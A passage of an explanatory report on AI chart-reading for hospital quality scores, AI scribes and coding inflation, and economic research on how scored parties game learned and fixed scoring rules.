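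How much someone could inflate scores by rerunning the AI and choosing an answer depends on the system. In the pilot, three separate runs gave the same verdict on all 100 charts, so there would have been no other answer to choose. *AI-Driven Quality Improvement* (Quintero, Boussina and VanDenBerg, 2025), a presentation by members of the San Diego team, describes repeated runs as important for getting consistent results from smaller models. Repeated runs steady the score when the majority answer is used, but they inflate it when someone is free to pick which answer to report.

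Local adjustment, which the Forum calls tuning, is harder to police because hospitals have good reasons to do it. They write notes differently from one another, so a model that reads one hospital's charts well may misread another's. Tuning can mean training the model further on local records, rewording its instructions or changing how the software processes its answers.

Suppose a model scores 100 patients, 75 of whom received the required care, and makes eight mistakes, four in each direction. The score is 75, which is correct because the mistakes cancel out, and the model is 92 percent accurate. The hospital's staff review the failures, find the four that are wrong and adjust the model until it gets them right. The score is now 79 and the model is 96 percent accurate, so the score has become less accurate even though the model has improved. This can happen without any intention to cheat,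 because staff have less reason to review the passes.

A minimum accuracy standard would not show whether a model's errors favor the hospital. The Forum's experts discussed a threshold such as 90 percent and whether every hospital should have to meet the same one. A model that is 90 percent accurate can be wrong about ten of 100 patients, and if all ten errors favor the hospital, the hospital's score is ten points too high. That is nearly as large as the effect of the San Diego trial. A program owner would need to know how many errors raised the score and how many lowered it.

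The Forum points out that overall accuracy is also a poor guide when the event is rare. If one patient in 100 suffers a certain complication, a model that never flags it is 99 percent accurate but gives every hospital a perfect score for avoiding it.

Some of the Forum's experts would go further and let each hospital choose its own model, as long as it met the standard. Others objected that scores from different models would not be comparable, and that small or rural hospitals could not afford the better systems. Hospitals compete for a fixed sum under hospital value-based purchasing, so a large hospital with a well-tuned model could take income from a small one that gives the same care.

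Comparisons over time are also uncertain because vendors update their models, and the experts did not agree on how large a change should require new tests. Once a model is tuned, its earlier accuracy figures no longer apply. The Forum also warns that models trained on past care may build in lower expectations for groups of patients who received worse care.

Independent evaluators could check all this, but the Forum says that none yet exist for AI-scored measures, and that there is no agreed standard for testing those measures. Some of its experts worried about the cost and about creating a "cottage industry" of validators. The draft recommends that hospitals disclose how they tuned a model and that developers design measures to account for gaming, including attempts to influence the model's output directly.

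### Whether anyone pays on AI scores yet

In September 2025, the Forum described program owners as only considering AI-scored measures for regional or national use. AuntMinnie's *NQF seeks comments on 'high stakes' healthcare quality measurement* covered the draft when it came out. The Forum planned a final version for spring 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. Covered California (2025), the state's health insurance marketplace, was among those who replied to the draft, and it welcomed AI-scored measures on condition that national standards govern them.

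No Medicare program appears to pay on a measure that CMS has defined as AI-scored, and CMS's criteria for new measures would make one awkward to introduce. CMS's *2026 Measures Under Consideration List* says that measures should be free for public use and have no proprietary components, and that any proprietary algorithm needs written consent. For the digital measures CMS prefers, developers must supply test cases on which the measure is always right. A published rule can easily meet that requirement, but a language model that is right 92 percent of the time would have trouble doing so unless the test cases were very simple.

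CMS wants measures that software can calculate from standardized electronic data. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2026) repeats that goal and mentions a different use of AI, a tool that CMS's contractor is developing to help committees review proposed measures. Digital measures and AI chart reading are rival ways to eliminate manual abstraction. Digital measures avoid the uncertainty of interpreting notes, but someone has to enter the facts in the right fields, which the Forum regards as a burden on doctors. Boussina and colleagues present their system as the alternative because it can use the notes that doctors already write.

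AI has entered paid measures anyway, through hospitals' own reporting. UC San Diego now uses a language model and human reviewers, instead of an outside contractor, to read its SEP-1 charts for official reports to CMS. NCQA's *Quality Measurement* describes AI as rapidly changing how health insurers abstract charts and submit results. NCQA, a nonprofit, publishes HEDIS, a set of measures for comparing health plans, and some of these measures count toward Medicare's star ratings and so toward bonuses. It has invited plans and their vendors to work out together what responsible use of AI looks like.

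The published rule for SEP-1 stays the same when a model replaces a contractor in reading charts, so CMS can base payment on a model's reading without having adopted an AI-scored measure. The payment then depends on a system the hospital chose and set up. At UC San Diego, the safeguard is that the hospital's own staff check the model's findings.

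## What happens when AI also writes the records?

Staff at UC San Diego check the model's reading of a sepsis case against the patient's chart. This check works only if the chart accurately describes what happened, and software now drafts a growing share of charts. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Coding software then searches the record and proposes the diagnoses and services to bill. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026, according to GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026).

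### From a conversation to a bill

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about tiredness and mentions in passing that her ankles swell.

1. The doctor asks for her consent and starts the recording, often on a phone.
2. A language model turns the recording into a draft note. In Stanford's emergency department, the software filled in four sections (history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan) within minutes, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*.
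3. The doctor reviews, edits and signs the draft, which is the usual procedure according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. At Stanford, a line in the note attests to the review.
4. A human coder, a program or both go through the signed note and the rest of the record, including laboratory results and lists of past problems, and choose codes.
5. The codes go to the insurer on a claim, and the insurer pays accordingly.

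A doctor typing from memory might have left out the woman's swollen ankles. The AI scribe's draft includes them, and coding software may then propose heart failure. She could end up with a diagnosis she needs, or with one that no test supports.

Codes affect payment differently in clinics and hospitals. For an office visit, US doctors choose among up to five billing levels, depending on how long the visit took or how difficult the decisions were. For a hospital stay, a secondary diagnosis can move the patient into a better-paid group. About a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes can do this, according to the coding specialist Cheryl Ericson in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*.

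The doctor is the only reviewer who heard the conversation. A coder can question a diagnosis but has to work from the written record. GAO reports that hospitals already widely use software that suggests codes to human coders, and that newer tools may assign codes without a human coder. Where that happens, the doctor's signature may be the last human check before the bill goes out.

The check matters because drafts contain mistakes. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that a trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking, and both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies. But doctors use scribes partly to save time. GAO cites a study in which scribes saved two minutes per appointment, and a careful review uses up some of that saving.

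GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. One developer reported that its coding software was more than 95 percent accurate at a system with five hospitals, but that figure doesn't show whether the errors raised or lowered the bills. Some AI scribes keep no recording or transcript, so nobody can later compare the note with the conversation. GAO concluded that the overall effect on health spending is uncertain, though its assessment was a short technology briefing rather than an audit.

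Vendors increasingly sell AI scribes as a source of income. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, a policy brief, traces this partly to competition. After Doximity released a free scribe, other vendors had to compete on what their software does with the transcript. The brief quotes Ambience Healthcare, which advertised in 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". In NIHCM's *Hannah Neprash on Ambient AI Scribes*, Neprash, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, says some vendors promise to maximize the number and severity of recorded diagnoses, which raises risk-adjusted payments.

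### Higher bills for office visits

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Trilliant Health, a health care data company, used claims from all types of insurers to calculate the share of office visits billed at the two highest levels from 2018 to 2024. For established patients, the share rose at every system, by 7 to 12 percentage points. For new patients, it rose by 13 to 20 points, and one system went from 60.5 to 80 percent.

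These figures can't show what effect the scribes had, because the study has no comparison group. Adoption sped up only in the last two years or so, but the rise is measured from 2018. Bills were also rising elsewhere. Trilliant's earlier analysis found that the share of physician office visits billed at the fourth level grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. In 2021, new billing rules put less weight on how much history and examination a doctor recorded, and more on the difficulty of the decisions or the total time.

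Trilliant thinks fuller notes are the most likely explanation. Doctors may have billed too little in the past because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for false claims. Trilliant considers fraud unlikely, since it would require some kind of conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. That is a fair argument against fraud, but documentation inflation can happen without a conspiracy, because vendors who sell to customers under the same payment rules all have a reason to build software that finds billable details.

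*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares doctors who adopted an AI scribe with colleagues who didn't. The study covered 1,565 physicians at UCSF Health from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Billing in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Afterward, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than non-adopters. Medicare uses these units to price doctors' work, and at its 2025 rates the difference was worth $3,044 a year per physician. Adopters also had 0.80 more visits a week.

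Billed units rose by 5.8 percent and visits by 2.8 percent, according to UCSF, so about half of the extra billing came from more visits and the rest from higher billing per visit. The increase per visit could reflect additional services, more accurate codes or upcoding, and Holmgren and colleagues could not tell which. Insurers denied claims equally often for doctors who used a scribe and those who did not, which UCSF interprets as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. This is weak evidence, because an insurer can pay a claim without reviewing the chart. Doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed in ways the comparison did not account for.

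Other estimates of the extra income vary widely:

- A study of five health systems found $167 a month per clinician from additional visits alone, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*.
- The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health tools, reported that one system gained $1,004 a month per provider, according to Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*.
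- One vendor advertises $13,000 a year per clinician, more than four times the UCSF estimate.

Neprash puts the price of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. A health system that paid those prices and got UCSF's results would not recover the cost through billing, so it would have a reason to push for more visits or higher codes.

Neprash and her colleague Paige Nong are running a larger controlled study, using Medicare claims from across the United States to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes. They will measure visits, diagnoses per visit, the share of visits billed at higher levels, and total spending, according to *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* (McDill, 2026). The NIHCM Foundation is paying for the study, which the researchers expect to finish in December 2026. Its main advantage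 over the UCSF study is that it covers many health systems. But because it relies on claims, it may show that scribes raise coding intensity without showing whether the new codes are right.

### Hospital stays and the $2.3 billion estimate

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers covering about one in three Americans, estimated in March 2026 that about $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied" to more aggressive coding with AI. That total includes $663 million in inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient care (*New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...*). The estimate is based on commercial insurance claims from April 2022 to March 2025, according to HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance staff.

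The detailed brief behind the announcement covers only inpatient claims, which make up less than a third of the total. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by the association's data partner, Blue Health Intelligence, of plans with about 62 million members. The analysis covered stays that a hospital can code as either simple or complicated. The share coded as complicated rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others.

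The analysts estimated the cost by calculating what insurers would have paid if the mix of simple and complicated stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. They concluded that coding explained about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024. This method can't distinguish changes in coding from changes in patients' health, because a hospital whose patients really became sicker would also have a costlier mix.

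The analysts therefore looked for a diagnosis whose treatment should appear on the claim. They chose anemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. They compared hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30 percent to hospitals where it had changed less.

| Share of maternity stays | Fast-growth hospitals | Other hospitals |
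|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Anemia code, early 2025 | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growth hospitals, recorded anemia tripled, rising 8.3 percentage points, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 points. But these hospitals started with half the others' rate of recorded anemia. If the others' rate was about right, nearly half of the rise brought the fast-growth hospitals up to that rate, and the rest took them above it. Sorting hospitals by growth also exaggerates the contrast, since a hospital with an unusually low rate in 2022 was more likely to end up in the fast-growth group.

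An audit at one hospital system is more direct evidence. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of its maternity stays with the anemia code rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. A Blue Cross insurer reviewed some of these cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If the reviewed cases were typical, fewer than 5 percent of the system's maternity patients had the anemia it was billing for. The insurer had a financial interest in the result. It also chose an extreme case, so the audit shows how far coding inflation can go rather than how common it is.

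In September the association published a newer analysis of inpatient bills. More intense care added $942 million to its members' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, according to Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. More frequent secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockage rose by 55 percent and of excess acid in the body by 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Transfusions again did not rise to match recorded anemia. The $942 million is not an update of the $2.3 billion, because it covers different years and leaves out outpatient care.

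Neither Trilliant's analysis nor the Blue Cross research proves that AI caused the increases. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew, without knowing which ones used AI for which patients. Their evidence for a link to AI is the timing, adoption surveys and vendors' press releases. They also cite federal inspectors who found that hospitals were increasingly billing at higher severity levels from 2014 to 2019, before generative AI tools arrived. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) concludes that many questions remain unanswered. The maternity data are good evidence that some hospitals inflated their records, but they don't show how much of this was due to AI.

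### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals answer that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (August 2026) cites an aging population, more chronic disease and the shift of simpler care out of hospitals, which leaves them with the harder cases. It also cites a rise of about 5 percent from 2019 to 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which is meant to reflect how severe their patients' illnesses are. The association also argues that changes to visit billing rules and diagnosis code sets altered the data, and that clinicians and hospitals remain legally responsible for every code, whatever software they use.

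Vendors also say that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). On that view, the higher bills are more accurate than the old ones.

Ericson objects to using transfusion to test whether the anemia code is justified. Doctors first treat heavy bleeding after childbirth with fluids and drugs that make the womb contract. Under the official coding rules, a secondary diagnosis counts if it required evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or more nursing, so the anemia code can be correct for a woman who had no transfusion. Greater attention to maternal bleeding since 2019 may also have led hospitals to recognize more of it. Ericson concedes that some consulting companies have stretched the definition and that some hospitals probably over-report the condition.

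Finally, the association argues that insurers accuse hospitals of inflating diagnoses while telling the government that their own Medicare Advantage members are sicker, which raises the insurers' payments. One insurer settled federal allegations of upcoding in March 2026, and Massachusetts sued another in May.

The insurers' own coding is a good reason to distrust their motives, but it has no bearing on whether hospitals' codes are accurate. The rise in the case-mix index is weak evidence of sicker patients, because it is calculated from the same codes that are in dispute. Simpler care has moved to clinics, which affects many kinds of stay, and the Blue Cross cost estimates do not rule out that explanation. But it can't explain the maternity pattern, because most births still take place in hospitals. Aging can't explain that pattern either, since new mothers are not an aging population, and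 better recognition of bleeding should have raised the anemia rate at the other hospitals too.

### Telling fuller records from inflated ones

Insurers have mostly checked diagnoses against treatments, because treatments appear on claims. Laboratory values would be a better check for conditions that a lab test can confirm. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 births a year, 100 women each year have hemoglobin low enough after delivery to count as anemia. Coders record anemia in 40 women one year and 120 the next, while 10 women receive transfusions each year. From the claims alone, the whole increase would look like inflation, because transfusions did not rise. The blood tests would show that up to 60 of the 80 added codes could be correct and at least 20 must be wrong. Hospitals have these results, but insurers usually see only the claims.

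For conditions without a clear laboratory test, researchers can check whether the new codes predict outcomes such as death or readmission. Sukul and colleagues used this approach to study the longer claim form of 2011. If patients whose heart failure first appears in a scribe's note later die or return to hospital about as often as other heart failure patients, the scribe found real illness. If they do as well as patients without the diagnosis, the scribe mostly added wording to the record. The comparison has to account for severity, because newly found cases are often milder.

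None of these tests identifies the cause. To find it, researchers would need to know when each clinician began using a tool, as Holmgren and colleagues did, and link those dates to laboratory results. Randomly deciding who gets the tool first would be better. If the vendor has kept the recordings, an audit comparing them with the notes could show what the software added.

Treatments also become less useful as evidence once payment depends on them. An insurer that pays for anemia only after a transfusion gives hospitals a reason to transfuse patients who don't need one. Under the official rules, an inexpensive repeat blood test may be enough to support the code.

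### How insurers respond

Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, said investors, insurers and providers acknowledge in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, reports that she sees three options for insurers. They can pay the higher bills, move expensive visits to a cheaper level, or lower their rates for everyone.

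Many insurers have chosen the second, which is called downcoding. Their programs look for providers who bill an unusual number of visits at the two highest levels and pay for those visits one level lower, which reduces the payment by about $50 on average. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers often do this automatically, without reading the medical record, and then reverse many of the reductions when providers appeal. The association gives no reversal rate, so it is hard to judge how often the reductions are wrong.

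Automatic downcoding saves an insurer the expense of reading charts, but it judges a provider by how unusual its bills are. It can therefore penalize a clinic that codes accurately but specializes in complicated patients, and miss one that inflates its codes as much as its neighbors do. If AI scribes raise everyone's billing at once, the threshold for an unusual bill rises too. Medicare's uniform cut to insurers' risk scores also fails to distinguish accurate coding from inflated coding.

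Ericson notes that most contracts also let insurers change their policies by giving notice, and that hospitals that object may have to leave the network. She thinks Aetna introduced its severity payment policy for Medicare Advantage patients this way.

Each of these measures gives providers another reason to buy documentation software. When an insurer downgrades a visit, the doctor needs a more detailed note to win the appeal, and a scribe produces longer notes. Ericson believes many insurers are adopting AI faster than hospitals and using it to challenge more claims. The appeals cost both sides money and give patients no extra care.

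### Scoring text that another model wrote

An AI-scored measure would use much the same input as the billing software. In the simplest case, an AI scribe drafts the note, a doctor signs it, and the scoring model searches it for evidence of good care. The model scores the visit from the note alone, and a vendor may have designed the note to support higher bills or satisfy a reviewer.

Better notes would fix some errors in today's scores. English practices recorded much less lifestyle advice after payment for it ended, and some doctors probably kept giving it without typing it in. An AI scribe would record that advice, but it can also turn a passing remark into a recorded intervention. Suppose 100 patients need advice about exercise and a doctor properly advises 60. Typed notes mention it for 40 of them, so the score is 40 instead of 60. If the doctor gives the same advice but uses a scribe,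 the scribe records all 60 and also adds "discussed exercise" for 15 patients who heard a single sentence about it, so the score is 75.

Longer notes could add to this problem. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarizes a study in which scribes modestly cut the median time doctors spent on documentation while their notes got longer. A longer note gives a scoring model more sentences that might satisfy a rule, which matters for models like the one in the San Diego pilot that tended to infer too much from little evidence.

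A vendor could also tune a scribe to a quality measure, as vendors already do for billing. For SEP-1, the software could prompt the doctor for a reason whenever the fluid dose falls short. Doctors would give some sound reasons and some merely convenient ones, and the signed notes might read alike. No published study has tested such a scribe against a scoring model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

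AI scribes can also affect fixed indicators. If a hospital's clinics adopt scribes, its patients will arrive with more recorded illness, which lowers its readmission ratio. GAO warns that hospitals and small practices with little money may be unable to afford these tools, so some payments could shift to hospitals with better software.

A measure scored by AI is more exposed to AI-written records than one based on codes alone, because it depends on the wording of the notes as well as the codes drawn from them. AI scoring also removes an independent reader. When a person extracts the data from a chart, someone other than the treating doctor has to find the account believable. If software drafts the note, assigns the codes and scores the care, the only person left to object is the doctor who signs the note, and her own score depends on it.

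The recording could provide an independent check. An auditor could listen to a sample of visits and compare them with the notes, which was never possible when doctors typed from memory. Trilliant makes a similar argument about billing disputes, assuming that scribes leave a digital record of every visit. But some vendors don't store the recordings, and keeping them raises the risk of a privacy breach. A program owner that wanted this check would have to require hospitals, before scoring began, to keep the recordings.

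## Is a score learned from data harder to game than a fixed formula?

Software that drafts notes and proposes codes makes it easier for a hospital to change its records, but how much the hospital gains depends on how the score uses them. Computer scientists and economists study this problem as strategic classification, which means sorting or scoring people who know the rule and can change what it measures. Their results apply to both published formulas and trained models, because both turn a list of features (recorded facts about a provider or its patients) into a number. The main difference is that a committee chooses the weights on those features for a fixed formula, while training picks the weights that best fit past data.

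### A game between the scorer and the scored

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features before Jury applies it, but changes cost him something. Jury wants its decisions to match what Contestant deserved on his original features. In the paper's units, acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so if he would otherwise be rejected, he will change his features whenever he can get accepted at a cost of less than 2.

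Their opening example is school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books to predict success. Parents who learn this can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the office wants families with more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 20 books to every family. With a cutoff at 50, any family that starts with more than 30 gets in. With a cutoff at 70, the office admits only the families it wanted, because a family that starts with 50 or fewer would have to buy at least 20 more.

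This remedy has two weaknesses that matter for hospitals. Deserving families must buy useless books, just as honest hospitals would miss a target that a program owner had raised to allow for inflated records. The remedy also depends on every family facing the same costs, because a family willing to buy 40 books would get in with 31.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can compute a nearly optimal rule from a sample of cases when costs behave like the price of books. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a locally best rule, meaning one that no small adjustment would improve. No efficient method can always find one unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists think are different are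 the same. These are worst-case results, so a program owner may still be able to find a better rule than the one it has.

### How the weights set the reward for gaming

Payment usually varies with the size of a score, so a version of the game without a single cutoff suits hospitals better. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, use one in which the cost of changing a feature rises with the square of the change. In its simplest form, the provider chooses its changes to maximize

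Σ wᵢ × changeᵢ − Σ changeᵢ² ÷ (2aᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on feature i, and aᵢ is larger when the feature is cheaper to change. One more unit of change adds wᵢ to the score and costs changeᵢ ÷ aᵢ. The provider stops when the two are equal, so feature i shifts by aᵢ × wᵢ, and the score rises by

unearned gain = Σ aᵢ × wᵢ²

Suppose a hospital score has two features. One is a coded diagnosis, which raises the score by making patients look sicker. Hospitals can add codes easily (a = 4). The other is a laboratory result. A hospital can improve it a little without better care, for instance by repeating a test until the reading looks good, but this is harder (a = 0.5).

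| Weights (diagnosis, laboratory) | Shift in diagnosis | Shift in laboratory result | Unearned gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Moving from equal weights to 0.8 on the diagnosis and 0.2 on the laboratory result more than doubles the gain, because the gain depends on the square of each weight. If the weights must add up to 1, the gain is smallest, at 0.44, when the diagnosis gets one-ninth of the weight and the laboratory result eight-ninths. A program owner might not want those weights, since the diagnosis may carry information that the laboratory result lacks.

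Gaming distorts a ranking mainly when hospitals differ in their ability to game, because an equal gain for every hospital would do little harm. Suppose two hospitals give identical care, but one has documentation software (a = 4 for diagnoses) and the other doesn't (a = 1). With a weight of 0.8 on the diagnosis, the hospital with the software gains 2.56 points and the other gains 0.64, a gap of 1.92 points unrelated to their patients. With a weight of 0.2, the gap is 0.12.

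A trained model may be harder to game because it can spread its weight over far more features than a committee would list. If a score rests on a single feature with a = 4 and a weight of 1, the unearned gain is 4. If it rests on ten such features with a weight of 0.1 each, the gain is only 0.4, provided that hospitals have to change each feature separately. An ambient scribe may remove this advantage, because if it can raise all ten features together for the cost of raising one, the gain is 4 again.

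The formula also counts every change as gaming, but a hospital can improve a laboratory result by treating the patient, and a program owner wants to reward that. Björkegren and colleagues say that their method does not cover report cards whose features directly affect quality. This strengthens the case for giving more weight to features that respond more to treatment than to paperwork, though the multitask problem remains for care that no feature captures.

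### Why training can favor what is easy to change

A committee can consider how easily a hospital could alter each item in a formula, but ordinary training only picks the weights that best predict the outcome in past records. If hospitals made those records before money depended on them, they had little reason to inflate diagnoses. The diagnoses then tracked illness fairly well, and a model may give them a large weight, such as the 0.8 in the example. Once the program starts paying by the score, hospitals change their coding and the diagnoses track illness less closely.

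Björkegren and colleagues chose a simulation that exposes how badly a learned score can fail when people respond to it. The outcome depends mostly on the behavior that is easiest to change, and ordinary regression put nearly all its weight on that behavior. Its average squared error was 0.27 on unmanipulated data and 3,961 after people responded to the rule. In another simulation, a common method for simplifying models also kept the feature that was easy to manipulate and discarded the one that was hard to manipulate.

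Retraining on the new data helps, but slowly. The error fell to 626 after one round, 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three, and took about a thousand rounds to reach 1.96. When each round used only the latest data, the weights kept swinging back and forth. A rule designed around the true costs of manipulation had an error of 1.94 immediately. But its error was 9.2 on data no one had manipulated, so using it where there is no gaming would reduce accuracy. The rule also needs decent estimates of manipulation costs. When the researchers doubled the cost estimates and ignored links between behaviors, the error rose to 10.8.

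Even perfect retraining doesn't give the most accurate rule. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model people who differ both in what they would do if nothing depended on it and in their ability to game. The observed feature mixes the two:

observed feature = natural level + m × weight × gaming ability

where m is how easy the feature is to manipulate in general. In their illustration, the best weight on untouched data is 1. A scorer who keeps refitting the rule as people respond ends up at 0.7, where the weight matches the data it produces. The best choice is lower still, at about 0.6. Reducing the weight slightly from 0.7 costs almost nothing in fit, because 0.7 is the best fit, but it reduces gaming and makes the data more informative. The scorer must then resist refitting, since the cleaner data would now justify a weight of about 0.75.

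With these numbers, if gaming ability is unrelated to the natural level and a rule that treats everyone alike has an error of 1, the error is about 0.87 with a weight of 1, 0.30 with 0.7 and 0.27 with 0.6. Most of the reduction here comes from refitting, and restraint adds little. In slides on the same model, Frankel and Kartik note that committing to a lower weight can help much more under other assumptions.

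A program owner may find it hard to keep a weight that its own analysts consider too low. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) considers an intermediary that combines several features into one score and shows the decision maker only that score. The most accurate score underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others, and the decision maker does better with it than with all the underlying data. For hospitals, the intermediary could be an independent measurement body. But putting less weight on diagnoses would give hospitals less credit for sicker patients, and so more reason to turn them away.

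Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find that as the incentive to score well grows, a score reflects gaming ability more and the trait that matters less. Showing the same data to more observers can also make it less informative for those who already used it. Diagnosis codes have this problem, since the same code can affect a hospital's payment for a stay and later its readmission ratio.

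The best evidence against this prediction comes from Brazil, where similar students took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school assessment or for admission to top universities. *Stakes and Signals* found that the gap between richer and poorer students widened when admission was at stake, as one would expect if richer students prepared more. Yet the scores became better predictors of how students did in college. Something similar could happen in hospitals where staff had been leaving real illnesses out of the record. Paying hospitals to record those illnesses would make the records more complete and fairer for a time. But the comparison is limited because preparing for a test can teach students something useful in college, whereas buying better coding software doesn't in itself improve a hospital's care.

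Removing some of the gameable part of a measure can also increase gaming. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) finds that this can happen in markets where a score sets a price, if the gameable part dominates the measure, because buyers come to trust the score and attach more money to it. It does not happen where a fixed number of places are given out by rank. Medicare uses similar versions of both approaches, paying private insurers by risk score but penalizing the worst quarter of hospitals for hospital-acquired conditions. The result would apply to the insurers only if CMS responded to cleaner risk scores by making payment depend more heavily on them, which it could choose not to do because it sets its payment formulas by regulation.

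### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested their method on people who earned real money from a score. Lenders in Kenya use phone-use data to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers try to behave in ways that raise their limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid people based on a scoring rule's predictions about them.

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones around Nairobi. An app recorded calls, texts and other activity, but not the content of messages, and gave each participant a weekly challenge. In some weeks participants had no incentive to change their behavior, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. The researchers had already used focus groups to find the easiest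 ways to change each behavior, and they discussed these with participants.

The responses gave them an estimate of how hard each behavior was to change:

- For each extra US cent per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. For each extra cent per person called during working hours, they called only half a person more.
- Outgoing calls were about 17 times as costly to change as outgoing texts.
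- Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to shift than simple averages.
- The most skilled tenth of participants found gaming at least 2.5 times as easy as the least skilled tenth did.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them either a standard rule or one designed to account for gaming, and either hid the rule or showed it with a payment calculator. The standard income rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts, because richer people in the sample called more and texted less. The rule that accounted for gaming kept most of the weight on calls and cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters.

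On average, people who had to guess the standard rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. People who could see the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these estimates is precise enough to rule out no change, but their directions fit the theory.

The researchers then compared the typical error in payments, combining the results for income, intelligence and overall phone activity:

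| | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Rule built to expect gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing participants the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. When participants could see both rules, the one built to account for gaming had 13 percent less error than the standard rule, and only 8 percent more than the standard rule had when it was hidden. The advantage was smaller for income alone, with an error of $3.66 against $3.87, based on only 74 and 91 weekly observations.

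Neither rule was accurate, as the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3, and phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income. So the experiment is better evidence about how to choose weights than about how well such scores work. Participants also had only weeks to learn, while hospitals have years and can hire consultants.

To copy the method, a program owner would need to know how much it costs hospitals to change each feature. Paying hospitals at random to change individual codes would be expensive and hard to defend. Asking people to estimate the costs may work instead. The researchers surveyed 177 people, including academics and staff of the center that ran the experiment, about how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. Hospital coders could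 probably rank diagnoses by how easy they are to add, although those who still work for hospitals would have a reason to mislead the program owner.

### Priority for heart transplants

A fixed rule can also put a large weight on something that doctors control. The US rule for allocating donor hearts to adults sorts patients into tiers of urgency. Since 2018 it has had six tiers instead of three, and a patient's tier depends partly on which device is supporting the heart. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device inside the aorta, go into the second tier. Patients with a durable implanted pump usually go into the fourth, a lower priority than they had under the old rule.

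*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that the share of patients supported by a balloon pump while awaiting a transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent after the change. The paper calls this the "device game" and connects it to strategic classification. Doctors have since moved toward newer temporary pumps, but the incentive remains.

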